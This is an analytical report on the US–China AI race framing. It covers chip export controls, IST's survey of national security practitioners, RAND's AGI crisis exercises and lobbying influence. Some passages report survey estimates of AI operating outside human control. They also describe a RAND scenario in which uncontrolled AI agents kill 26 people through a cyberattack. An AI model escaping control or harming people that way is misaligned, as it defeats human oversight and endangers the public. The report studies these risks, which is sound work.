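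This calculation leaves out smuggling. If smuggling reduced *B* and *C* by the same proportion, the threshold would not change. But it could reduce *B* more than *C*, because a Chinese laboratory might need only a limited number of smuggled chips to train a frontier model, while Huawei would still win ordinary customers. If *B* fell to 5 and *C* stayed at 4, the threshold would rise to 0.44, and controls would no longer be worthwhile even for the official who puts *p* at 0.4. Better enforcement would lower the threshold again, at some cost to companies that sell chips legally.

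The calculation also leaves out the military value of today's chips. If withholding them has a military benefit *M* whether or not decisive AI ever arrives, controls are worthwhile when *p* exceeds (*C* − *M*)/(*B* + *C*). With *M* at 1.5, the threshold drops to about 0.18, so the official who puts *p* at 0.2 should support controls. Mast's case for controls rests on this benefit, but *M* may be small, because a military may need few chips compared with a company that serves millions of customers, and may be able to get them despite the controls.

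People also disagree about *B* and *C*. Someone who thinks China could follow a few months behind the leader will give *B* a low value. Sacks gives *C* a high value because he thinks controls build up Huawei. McGuire thinks China will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington sells, which implies a low *C*. If *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, and even a firm skeptic about AGI might accept controls.

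Chipmaking equipment affects both sides of the inequality. If the United States and its allies keep the best machines out of China, Chinese factories will take longer to produce enough chips, which raises *p*. Huawei will also find it harder to turn extra customers into better products, which lowers *C*. Restricting the machines would therefore help hold Huawei back, and an official who wants to sell chips mainly for that purpose would have less reason to sell them.

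## What surveys and exercises show officials believe

Whether chip controls look worthwhile to an official depends a good deal on when they expect decisive AI, and few officials give a date in public. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners for dates, among other things, in a confidential survey. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the results in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*. RAND instead runs exercises in which officials and analysts manage an imaginary AGI crisis, and records how they argue.

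Most of the people IST surveyed expect AGI by the early 2030s, but they disagree about how fast the United States should go. IST did not ask them directly whether the country must beat China.

### Who took the survey

IST invited 350 people it found through its professional networks and other participants' suggestions. Those who finished received $150 for 30 to 50 minutes of work. Sixteen of them answered in an interview, where people may give more socially acceptable answers than they would alone.

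About 87% of the respondents work or have worked for the US government, typically for ten years. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Pentagon, 36% in the State Department and 33% in White House offices. Only 17% (about 16 people) had worked in or for Congress, and 9% (about nine people) in the Commerce Department. The survey is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the two institutions that have fought hardest over chip exports. The published results also combine serving officials with former ones, who may have more time to think about AI but no longer make decisions.

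The sample is not random. Some 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials who consider AI a fad would have had less reason to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who think AI is important and share IST's interest in its risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark cofounded, funded the project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the institute altered the answers, but a funder more worried about China might have wanted different questions.

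These are serious weaknesses, but the alternative may be no data at all. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, said at the launch that her organization had found national security officials very hard to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### AGI in 2032

Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. IST defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032. About 63% expected AGI by that year and 80% by 2035. The median date for moving from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 people said it would never happen.

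These dates are much earlier than 2047, the year by which AI researchers in 2023 gave even odds of reaching a somewhat different milestone. Several respondents said their own forecasts had shortened in recent months. Sriram Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI seems to be a minority view within this group. It may be more common in the administration as a whole, since the people who agree with him may be the ones who didn't reply.

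The dates are also rough, because about one respondent in six had trouble with the format. Seventeen put their three years in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than the 50% date, and two more reversed the order completely. For the 17, IST kept only the central guess, so the median of 2032 is safer to use than the ranges around it.

Among respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and 39% were skeptical. Waiting to see whether AGI is close before spending heavily on it depends on having such signs, so an official who expects none has a reason to prepare early even if he thinks AGI is a decade away.

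### Losing control

IST asked for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. But respondents disagreed widely, so the median doesn't represent a shared opinion. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters toward both ends, because many respondents thought the event fairly unlikely and many others thought it more likely than not.

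The figure's meaning has already changed as people have repeated it. The web version, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, reads "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which presents a probability estimate as a share of respondents. At the launch, according to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control in that time. A typical estimate of one in three is alarming, but it means the typical respondent thought the event would probably not happen.

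When IST asked respondents about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050, only 26% put the chance at 10% or more. A majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Most therefore seem to believe that AI could escape control without killing millions, perhaps because people would regain control or because the system would do limited damage. Officials who believe this might favor better monitoring over a halt to development.

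### The 61% who see too much risk

In IST's survey, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, attribute this view to "a majority of respondents".

The calculation covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to two questions, one about the risk and one about how much of it society should accept for the benefits of AI leadership. Their answers fell into bands, which produced the following result:

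| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher band | 45% | 25 |
| In the same band | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower band | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The nine in the same band could be slightly above or below their limit. An appendix chart is titled "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold", but only 45% of the people in the chart did so.

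Nobody knows whether the other 55 respondents would have put the risk above or below their limit. If all of them had put it below, the share of the sample with the risk at or above their limit would be 31%. If none had, it would be 80%. Many of the 55 may have had good reason not to answer, because 24% of respondents to the second question were too uncertain to name a limit. The limits that others named varied widely. About 35% of respondents set theirs below a 1% chance of catastrophe, but 12% set it at 20% or higher.

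Even with an accurate count, we would not know what these people want the government to do. In RAND's model of the race, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate may accelerate too, despite the danger. Someone could consider the present risk intolerable and still think an American pause would not change it.

### Speed, safety and China

The policy questions are more useful for that purpose, though none of them gets all the way to the race.

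| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States favor speed or safety in AI development? | Balance the two: 38% | Safety: 32%; speed: 29% |
| How will AI affect the risk of US–China escalation? | Increase it: 54% | Reduce it: 7%; unsure: 27%; other: 12% |
| Should the United States seek arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | Yes: 61% | No: 10%; unsure: 17%; other, mostly qualified support: 13% |
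| Which kind of AI should developers prioritize? | A tie at 28% between general-purpose AI with low autonomy and narrow AI with high autonomy | Narrow with low autonomy: 22%; general-purpose with high autonomy: 10% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the balance between speed and safety as "slightly skewed toward caution", but the difference is about three people. If IST had drawn its 111 respondents at random, the usual margin of error on a result near 50% would be about 9 points in either direction, and the uncertainty is larger for a sample of volunteers. The group is best read as evenly divided. Strong views were more common on the safety side, with 12% saying they would strongly prioritize safety and only 2% speed.

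The result on escalation is much firmer, because the gap between 54% and 7% is too wide to be explained by who happened to reply. But it is compatible with any view of the race. Aschenbrenner and his critics, Rendall and colleagues, all fear war but draw opposite conclusions about racing.

Support for arms control is just as easy to overinterpret. The question was about weapons that use AI, so a respondent could want a treaty on autonomous drones and also want American laboratories to reach AGI first. Some who gave qualified answers doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement. Overall, respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to reduce catastrophic risk. Many apparently want the government to try for an agreement but don't expect much from it.

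The last question in the table produced the most awkward result for supporters of a race to AGI. Just 10% of respondents would prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected companies to build. Most practitioners in the sample would rather have tools that are either less general or less autonomous. But the question didn't mention China, and people who would prefer that nobody built such systems may change their answer if they think Beijing is about to build them.

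The survey's closest question to one about a race was in the section on nuclear weapons, where 72% of respondents were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in nuclear command and control would intensify an arms race. Only 42 people took that section, most of them specialists in defense or in weapons of mass destruction. Their answers don't show whether they would want to end such a race or win it.

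Fear of losing ground to a rival does appear elsewhere. When IST asked practitioners about risks from military AI, the risk that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority had the third-highest score. It scored somewhat below AI that speeds up operations beyond what commanders can follow and below weapons that kill without human authorization.

### Hype and racing in their own words

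The optional open questions produced the survey's best evidence on hype. Shanahan and Reiner write that every finding rests on the assumption that AI has the potential to be "extraordinarily powerful", so the questionnaire offered skeptics few answers that fit their views. Several used the comment fields instead. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy". Others accused companies of bending the definitions to attract investment, or complained that commercial models fail badly in national security work.

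Most of the comments expressed the opposite view. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report near-universal agreement that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress and adapts slowly. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote.

Both complaints can be right. One respondent thought the community overestimates what AI can do now and underestimates how hard it is to fit AI into military equipment, a view close to the normal technology thesis. Another thought people were greatly overestimating the returns from current AI and greatly underestimating its risks. On that view, overhyped AI is still a concern, because an unreliable system in the wrong job may do more harm than a reliable one.

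Many respondents blamed the confusion on a lack of technical skill in government. Officials who can't test a model themselves have to rely on the company selling it, and one respondent described policymakers as poorly equipped to tell hype from technical reality. Several wanted the government to pay for research into AI's limits. They also preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project". They objected less to competing than to who would control the work, because they feared such a project would deepen the government's reliance on a few firms.

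The comments contain at least three positions on the race. Some respondents emphasized winning the competition with China. Some would move resources into arms control measures even if that meant less raw capability. One thought the contest between American and Chinese frontier models might be less decisive than which models other countries' governments and armed forces choose to depend on. Sacks also describes a race for market share, but his argument is commercial, while this respondent's is about security.

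The published comments show that these positions exist but are a poor basis for estimating how common each is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help find themes in the comments, checked the results against the full text, and mostly summarized them with words such as "some" and "several". They describe a majority that would rather prevent a conflict than win one and a "vocal minority" that wants American primacy, but soon after write that no single theme commanded a majority.

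### RAND's imaginary crises

RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises are more useful for seeing what opinions depend on than for counting them. In most of them, 10 to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and experts brief the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis changes halfway through the exercise, usually for the worse.

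The scenario closest to a race with China is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that its own system has reached AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

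The players had no way to check the technical claims on which both reports depend. They couldn't tell whether China's timetable was realistic, or whether the American company had built AGI or had chosen a convenient threshold because it wanted money. Players disagreed about what AGI was, and their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had. They wanted a quick way to find out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, the premise that Fearon and Aschenbrenner dispute.

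In the absence of an answer, players fell back on what they already believed:

| What a player believed | What the player tended to recommend |
|---|---|
| The first to have AGI gains a lasting advantage | An aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing the government's normal procedures |
| Falling behind China is a greater danger than AI itself | Slowing China down or speeding up American companies |
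| AI itself is the greater danger | Giving up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China |

Many players also favored investment and looser energy rules to help American laboratories, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. A company could therefore gain a great deal by claiming to have AGI before anyone had tested the claim. This is a stronger argument for independent government testing than the survey comments provide, because it shows how the lack of testing could affect players' decisions.

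The exercise can't show whether officials think China is racing to AGI, because the scenario includes this as a premise from the start. A player who shared Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts would have had to set those doubts aside or dispute the intelligence.

A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, removed that certainty, and similar players focused much less on rivalry. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who did it. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should prepare for Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks, and they saw that they could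 hardly do both. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

In such a crisis, an official's general attitude to China may matter less than a single judgment by intelligence analysts. If that judgment is wrong, the United States could mobilize against the country whose help it most needs.

### Who the players were

The exercises don't represent the views of government officials alone. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 11 consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official among 12 players. The mix in other scenarios may differ. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues recruited more widely for a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts over ten runs (*Infinite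 Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). The argument about hype continued among those players, who disagreed over whether AI changes biological threats completely or only makes existing ones somewhat worse.

RAND chose officials partly because their offices dealt with AI or because they had shown an interest in it, much as IST did. Donors to RAND, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, helped pay for the work. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Players also represented the interests of their assigned departments, so someone playing the defense secretary may have argued for a military response without personally preferring one.

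Girven, who recommends the series as a way to rehearse a crisis, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. With that many runs, RAND should eventually be able to compare how different professions respond to the same crisis, which would be more informative than a summary of what players discussed.

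### The question only the public answered

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 ordinary Americans, a nationally representative sample. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% rated the importance of American leadership in AI a 10, and 72% rated it at least a 6. When asked how concerned they were about China leading in AI, 38% chose the highest level and 72% chose 6 or above.

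People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, after RAND controlled for sex, age and education, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND infers that unease about Chinese leadership comes from general attitudes to China, while enthusiasm for American leadership has more to do with the promise of the technology. If the same is true of officials, an impressive new model might make them keener on AI without making them more hostile to Beijing. Nobody has shown that it is, and officials see intelligence and face professional incentives that the public doesn't.

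RAND's survey questions don't quite support its conclusion that the public thinks winning the race should be a top national priority. Leadership in "development and use" could mean reaching AGI first, selling the most chips or using AI best in hospitals, and respondents did not have to weigh it against safety, health care or taxes. IST's practitioners faced harder trade-offs and split evenly, but that doesn't prove they care less about leading than the public does. They might have given the same high scores if IST had asked RAND's question.

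### Counting words instead of people

Another approach is to count how often people describe AI as a race. CSET did this for press coverage in 2020. Its *Mainframes* found that the Americans who most often used the language of competition to spur others to act came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Such language also served to motivate or criticize more often in Defense One, which carries opinion and analysis, than in Reuters news reports.

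The following year CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI: international competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common of the four, but more than 95% of articles used none of them, according to CSET's *Contending Frames*. Many of those were plain financial reporting.

Both counts end before ChatGPT's release, so they cover only the idea's earlier history. They also measure what newspapers printed, which is only loosely related to what officials thought. A senator may talk about China because he fears it, because he wants money for a laboratory in his state, or because other arguments no longer persuade his colleagues. Similar language recurs in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, in which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies a theme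 of "AI nationalism".

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, gathered public statements from the US and China and found influential people in each country who took extreme AI risks seriously. They explain that they looked for statements acknowledging such risks, so their collection can't show how many officials dismiss the risks.

Officials also speak differently in private. During a July 2026 war game about Taiwan for members of Congress and their staff, organizers asked reporters to leave the room so that participants could be more candid (Defense One, 2026). Closed meetings usually produce a summary that everyone can accept. After one that included the Democratic representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported broad agreement that capable, autonomous AI could pose serious risks, even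 though timelines were uncertain and the concept of AGI was disputed. This agreement means some policymakers will prepare for dangerous AI without first settling when AGI will come, but it doesn't cover what the participants would do about China.

### Measuring a change of mind

Neither IST nor RAND followed the same officials over time, so their work can't show whether a particular event changed anyone's views. IST collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026, before the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on July 16 and before incidents involving AI agents became public later that month. Anthropic released a major model on June 9, during the survey, so early and late respondents may have had different systems in mind.

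Repeating the survey with new people would give only limited evidence of whether opinion had changed. With two random samples of 111, a result near 50% would have to move by about 13 points for IST to be reasonably sure of a change. Samples recruited through professional networks could also differ because different people had passed on the invitation. Surveying the same 111 people again would avoid much of this problem, since IST could see who had changed their views and in which direction. It could also add the two questions it left out: whether China is trying to build AGI first, and whether the United States should race if it is.

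## Money, staff and expertise: why one framing spreads

Companies argue for what they want, foundations pay for staff, and vendors explain the technology to people who can't check the explanation. Politicians then repeat the arguments that work. A survey that followed the same officials for years could show that their views had changed, but not who changed them. Most of the published evidence about this influence concerns the race framing and comes from its critics.

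### What companies wanted when they mentioned China

Mark Zuckerberg testified at a Senate hearing on privacy in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which new laws would help. According to the official transcript (U.S. Senate, 2019), Zuckerberg proposed clearer privacy policies and more control for users. He also accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but said Americans had to be free to innovate in those areas "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

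Zuckerberg was using China to argue for a lighter rule, though he still accepted some regulation. His notes for the hearing went further and, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that Facebook had prepared the argument before anyone asked. They don't show that Zuckerberg thought it was false, although two years earlier, according to Transformer, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

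The same argument became common in disputes over antitrust law. In September 2021, 12 former security officials signed a letter warning that tougher antitrust law would help China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reports in its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* that the signatories' ties to such companies emerged a week later.

In January 2025, Scale AI ran a newspaper advertisement that directed readers to a letter with five requests. In the letter, its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, wrote that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He also thought Washington was spending its money badly and should copy leading technology companies. By his account, they put roughly 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put about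 90% into algorithms. Scale sells data, so a government that took his advice would spend far more on Scale's line of business. The company already had a $249 million Pentagon deal from 2022.

Some of Wang's requests are harder to explain by self-interest. He wanted the government's standards institute to develop ways of testing frontier models, which an opponent of all regulation would not have requested. He was also open about his timing, telling Albergotti (2025) in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* that he was responding to a White House that planned to support new technology aggressively and wanted the industry's advice.

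OpenAI made the broadest use of the rivalry with China. In March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, in which Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, made five main requests and connected each one to the rivalry.

| What OpenAI wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state rules on frontier models, such as California's SB 1047 | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
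| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material whatever the law says |
| Export rules that help American AI win customers abroad but still exclude China | Other countries might otherwise build on Chinese systems |
| Help with finance, electricity and permits | Investors' money might go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
| Faster government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces |

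The arguments for these requests depend on competition with China to very different degrees. Lehane complained that security approval for cloud software takes the government 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in business. If the longer review adds no protection, shortening it would make sense even if China had no AI industry. The argument for the copyright request depends much more on China. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost their right to train on copyrighted work, the race would be "effectively over". That is an exaggeration, because American companies could pay for licenses and would still have more money and better chips.

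Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI tried a similar argument in 2017, when Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's judgment, reported second-hand, but it is better evidence of salesmanship than a count of how often a company mentions China.

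### Whether the argument works

California's SB 1047 is a useful test because the governor put his reasons in writing. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website against it. On the site, the firm claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported.

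China was one argument among many against the bill. In Fortune (2024), opponents also complained of vague language, legal risk for developers and harm to start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, near the start of its letter that Chinese companies were catching up fast, and later that developers might leave for other states or countries, including China. Much of the rest was about start-ups, criminal penalties and the Constitution. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a financial interest in all these arguments.

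Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, without mentioning China. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. A veto message is a public justification and may leave out private reasons, but this one provides no evidence that the race framing defeated the bill.

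The framing failed more clearly in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

Companies spend a lot to be heard, whatever argument they use. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Technology leaders also fund campaigns, and had put $50 million into one political committee by February 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026)).

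### Who pays for the staff

Foundations can influence policy without lobbying, by paying for people to work in government. Open Philanthropy helped to start the Horizon fellowship and gave almost $3 million to support its 2022 fellows, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The fellowship pays for one or two years of full-time work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in such places. Fortune (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy's critics feared the fellows would turn Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

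Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could work on policies their funder cared about. Horizon replied that it had no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Both could be right, since a program that does not screen for ideology may still attract people who already think advanced AI is the most important subject in Washington.

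Open Philanthropy also had connections to the companies. It once gave OpenAI a $30 million grant, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article reporting these connections, and it also funds the Tarbell Center, where the journalist who wrote it is in residence. She still criticizes the race to AGI and names the foundation among those that shaped it, which is some reassurance about her independence. Her article grew out of a paper she wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not an independent check on his argument that the race is a fiction.

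The Trump administration drew on different people. David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, one of the Action Plan's three authors, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Policy moved from keeping China away from AGI to selling American products to the world.

The staff and the policy changed together, but this doesn't establish which change caused the other, since a president who already wants to sell chips will hire people who agree. The influence of individual fellows is also hard to establish. In January 2026 TechCongress, another fellowship program, placed a software developer in the office of Representative Lori Trahan. Five months later Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models. Nothing in the public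 record credits the fellow with the draft, and his stated interests are privacy, scams and market competition.

A better test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that requested one but did not get one. If the two groups' bills, hearings and votes were similar before the fellows arrived and differed afterward, the fellowship probably had an effect.

Some people gain influence by holding several positions at once. Eric Schmidt was already advising the Pentagon when he began to warn forcefully about Chinese AI in late 2017. Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Schmidt had essentially suggested the national commission on AI he later chaired. He had been less impressed by China before, she said, and its 2017 plan seems to have changed his mind.

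In November 2017 he forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020 and surpass it by 2025, but the best Chinese models were still months behind in late 2026. The commission's warnings persisted even though his forecast was wrong. Siegel doesn't think one or two people invented the idea of a race, and evidence supports her. Senator Ted Cruz warned about ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia in the fall of 2016, months before Beijing published its plan.

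### Learning about AI from the people who sell it

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice, and over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports for congressional committees. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats approved the reports. Republicans abolished the office in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. A modern equivalent would cost nearly $100 million by one estimate, about four times what Meta spends on lobbying. Congress has since expanded a technology team in its audit agency from 49 people to more than 100, which Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls "better than nothing".

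Company briefings fill much of the gap. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, says congressional staff come to him with only the instruction that their boss wants to do something on AI. The foundation takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies and runs fellowships, including the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, which requires no technical background. Such programs can teach staff what to ask a vendor, but few graduates will be able to check whether the answers are right.

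Practitioners in the IST survey also complained about a lack of expertise, and players in RAND's exercises had to respond to a company's claim of AGI without being able to check it. Vendors have the most influence when staff can't check their claims. A staff member can look up whether a bill would cover small companies, but not whether an unreleased model is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals.

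### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for this influence in the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings. She studied six hearings of a Judiciary subcommittee, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She first classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared.

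She found that witnesses and senators shared three beliefs. They agreed that AI had tremendous potential benefits and that nobody could stop its development. They also held what she calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. A senator who accepts all three will find it hard to argue for slowing AI down, because on those beliefs delay would sacrifice benefits, fail to stop AI's development and weaken the country.

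Her best evidence of influence concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that existing systems couldn't do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

On the other two themes, the order of the quotations doesn't support the idea that senators learned from the witnesses. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Also at the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforced the Chinese system. The head of a company that detects fake media warned against copying China's approach to regulation four hearings later. The senators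 may have picked up these ideas from lobbyists or newspapers, or come up with them on their own.

Industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants, but she also reports 21 witnesses, and ten of 21 would be just under half. She classes Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful models, as partly industry. She gives representative examples of themes but doesn't count how often each appeared. The study is good evidence that these ideas were widely shared in the hearings, but weaker evidence about who introduced them.

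### One race, opposite policies

By 2026, legislators routinely cited the race with China to justify all kinds of policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published in April, gives examples from both sides. Each legislator's argument needed at least one further assumption to connect the race to the policy.

| What the legislator wanted | Who cited the race | What else has to be true |
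|---|---|---|
| Environmental waivers for mineral refineries | Brett Guthrie, Republican | Environmental rules, more than cost, are holding refineries back |
| More coal for data centers | Andy Barr, Republican | Electricity limits American AI, and coal is a quick remedy |
| Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China | Gregory Meeks, Democrat | China can't soon make or smuggle enough chips of its own |
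| Chips that can verify their location | Brian Mast, Republican | Smuggling matters, and smugglers can't easily defeat the device |

The policies can even contradict each other. Sacks and Meeks both wanted to win the race, but Sacks wanted to sell chips to China and Meeks wanted to withhold them. In 2019, technology executives argued that breaking up their companies would help China. Biden rejected that reasoning two years later in an order on competition, which said that tolerating monopolies at home was not the answer to foreign monopolies. The AI Now Institute (2025) cites the order as a refutation of the companies' case. The order shows that a president could want both to compete with China and to enforce antitrust law more strictly, but it doesn't prove that smaller companies would compete better.

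When a premise supports both a policy and its opposite, the choice between them depends on other considerations, and those deserve most of the attention. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that competition with China is real but that people use the story to "unlock" policies that need to be evaluated on their own merits. Some legislators are tiring of talk of a race. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained in January that the phrase about winning the race with China had become commonplace and asked, "what strategies do we have?"

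### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the most common use of the race, as a reason to remove safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters want to win first and deal with the risks later. He doesn't dispute that AI raises national security problems. He asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer, and says this requires three assumptions:

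1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards improves national security overall.

Abiri thinks all three are wrong. He answers the first with figures from Stanford's AI Index, which show that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. An advantage that disappears so quickly is a poor reason to weaken safety rules permanently. But his figures can also support the other side. If the gap is only a few months, a rule that delays American companies by a few months could put China ahead. Aschenbrenner would also reply that a short lead is enough if progress accelerates sharply after AGI.

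He relies partly on evidence from other industries for the second assumption. Studies of environmental regulation have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and sometimes more innovation in clean technology. These findings are a fair answer to the claim that rules always slow companies down. They are less useful for judging a particular AI rule, because a requirement to report accidents costs much less than a requirement to get a license before training a model.

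He replies to the third that deregulation would also help America's enemies. In the near term it would remove defenses against cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Somewhat later, models could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term governments might deploy AGI they couldn't control. If several countries drop their safeguards because they fear one another, all of them become more vulnerable, which gives the article its title.

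American companies that cite China when they ask for relief from regulation are competing with companies that also face regulation, some of it much more intrusive. This complicates the usual claim that only the United States would be restricting itself. Abiri finds a milder version of the same reasoning in Beijing. When Chinese regulators completed their rules for generative AI in July 2023, they dropped a plan to license every service in advance. But they kept content controls, security assessments and a requirement to register algorithms.

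Abiri says the idea survives because it suits groups such as companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who like simple stories. His quotations from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show that the companies use the argument, but not that it persists because it suits them. His case against the policy would be equally strong if every executive believed the argument.

### Who gains if AI is hype

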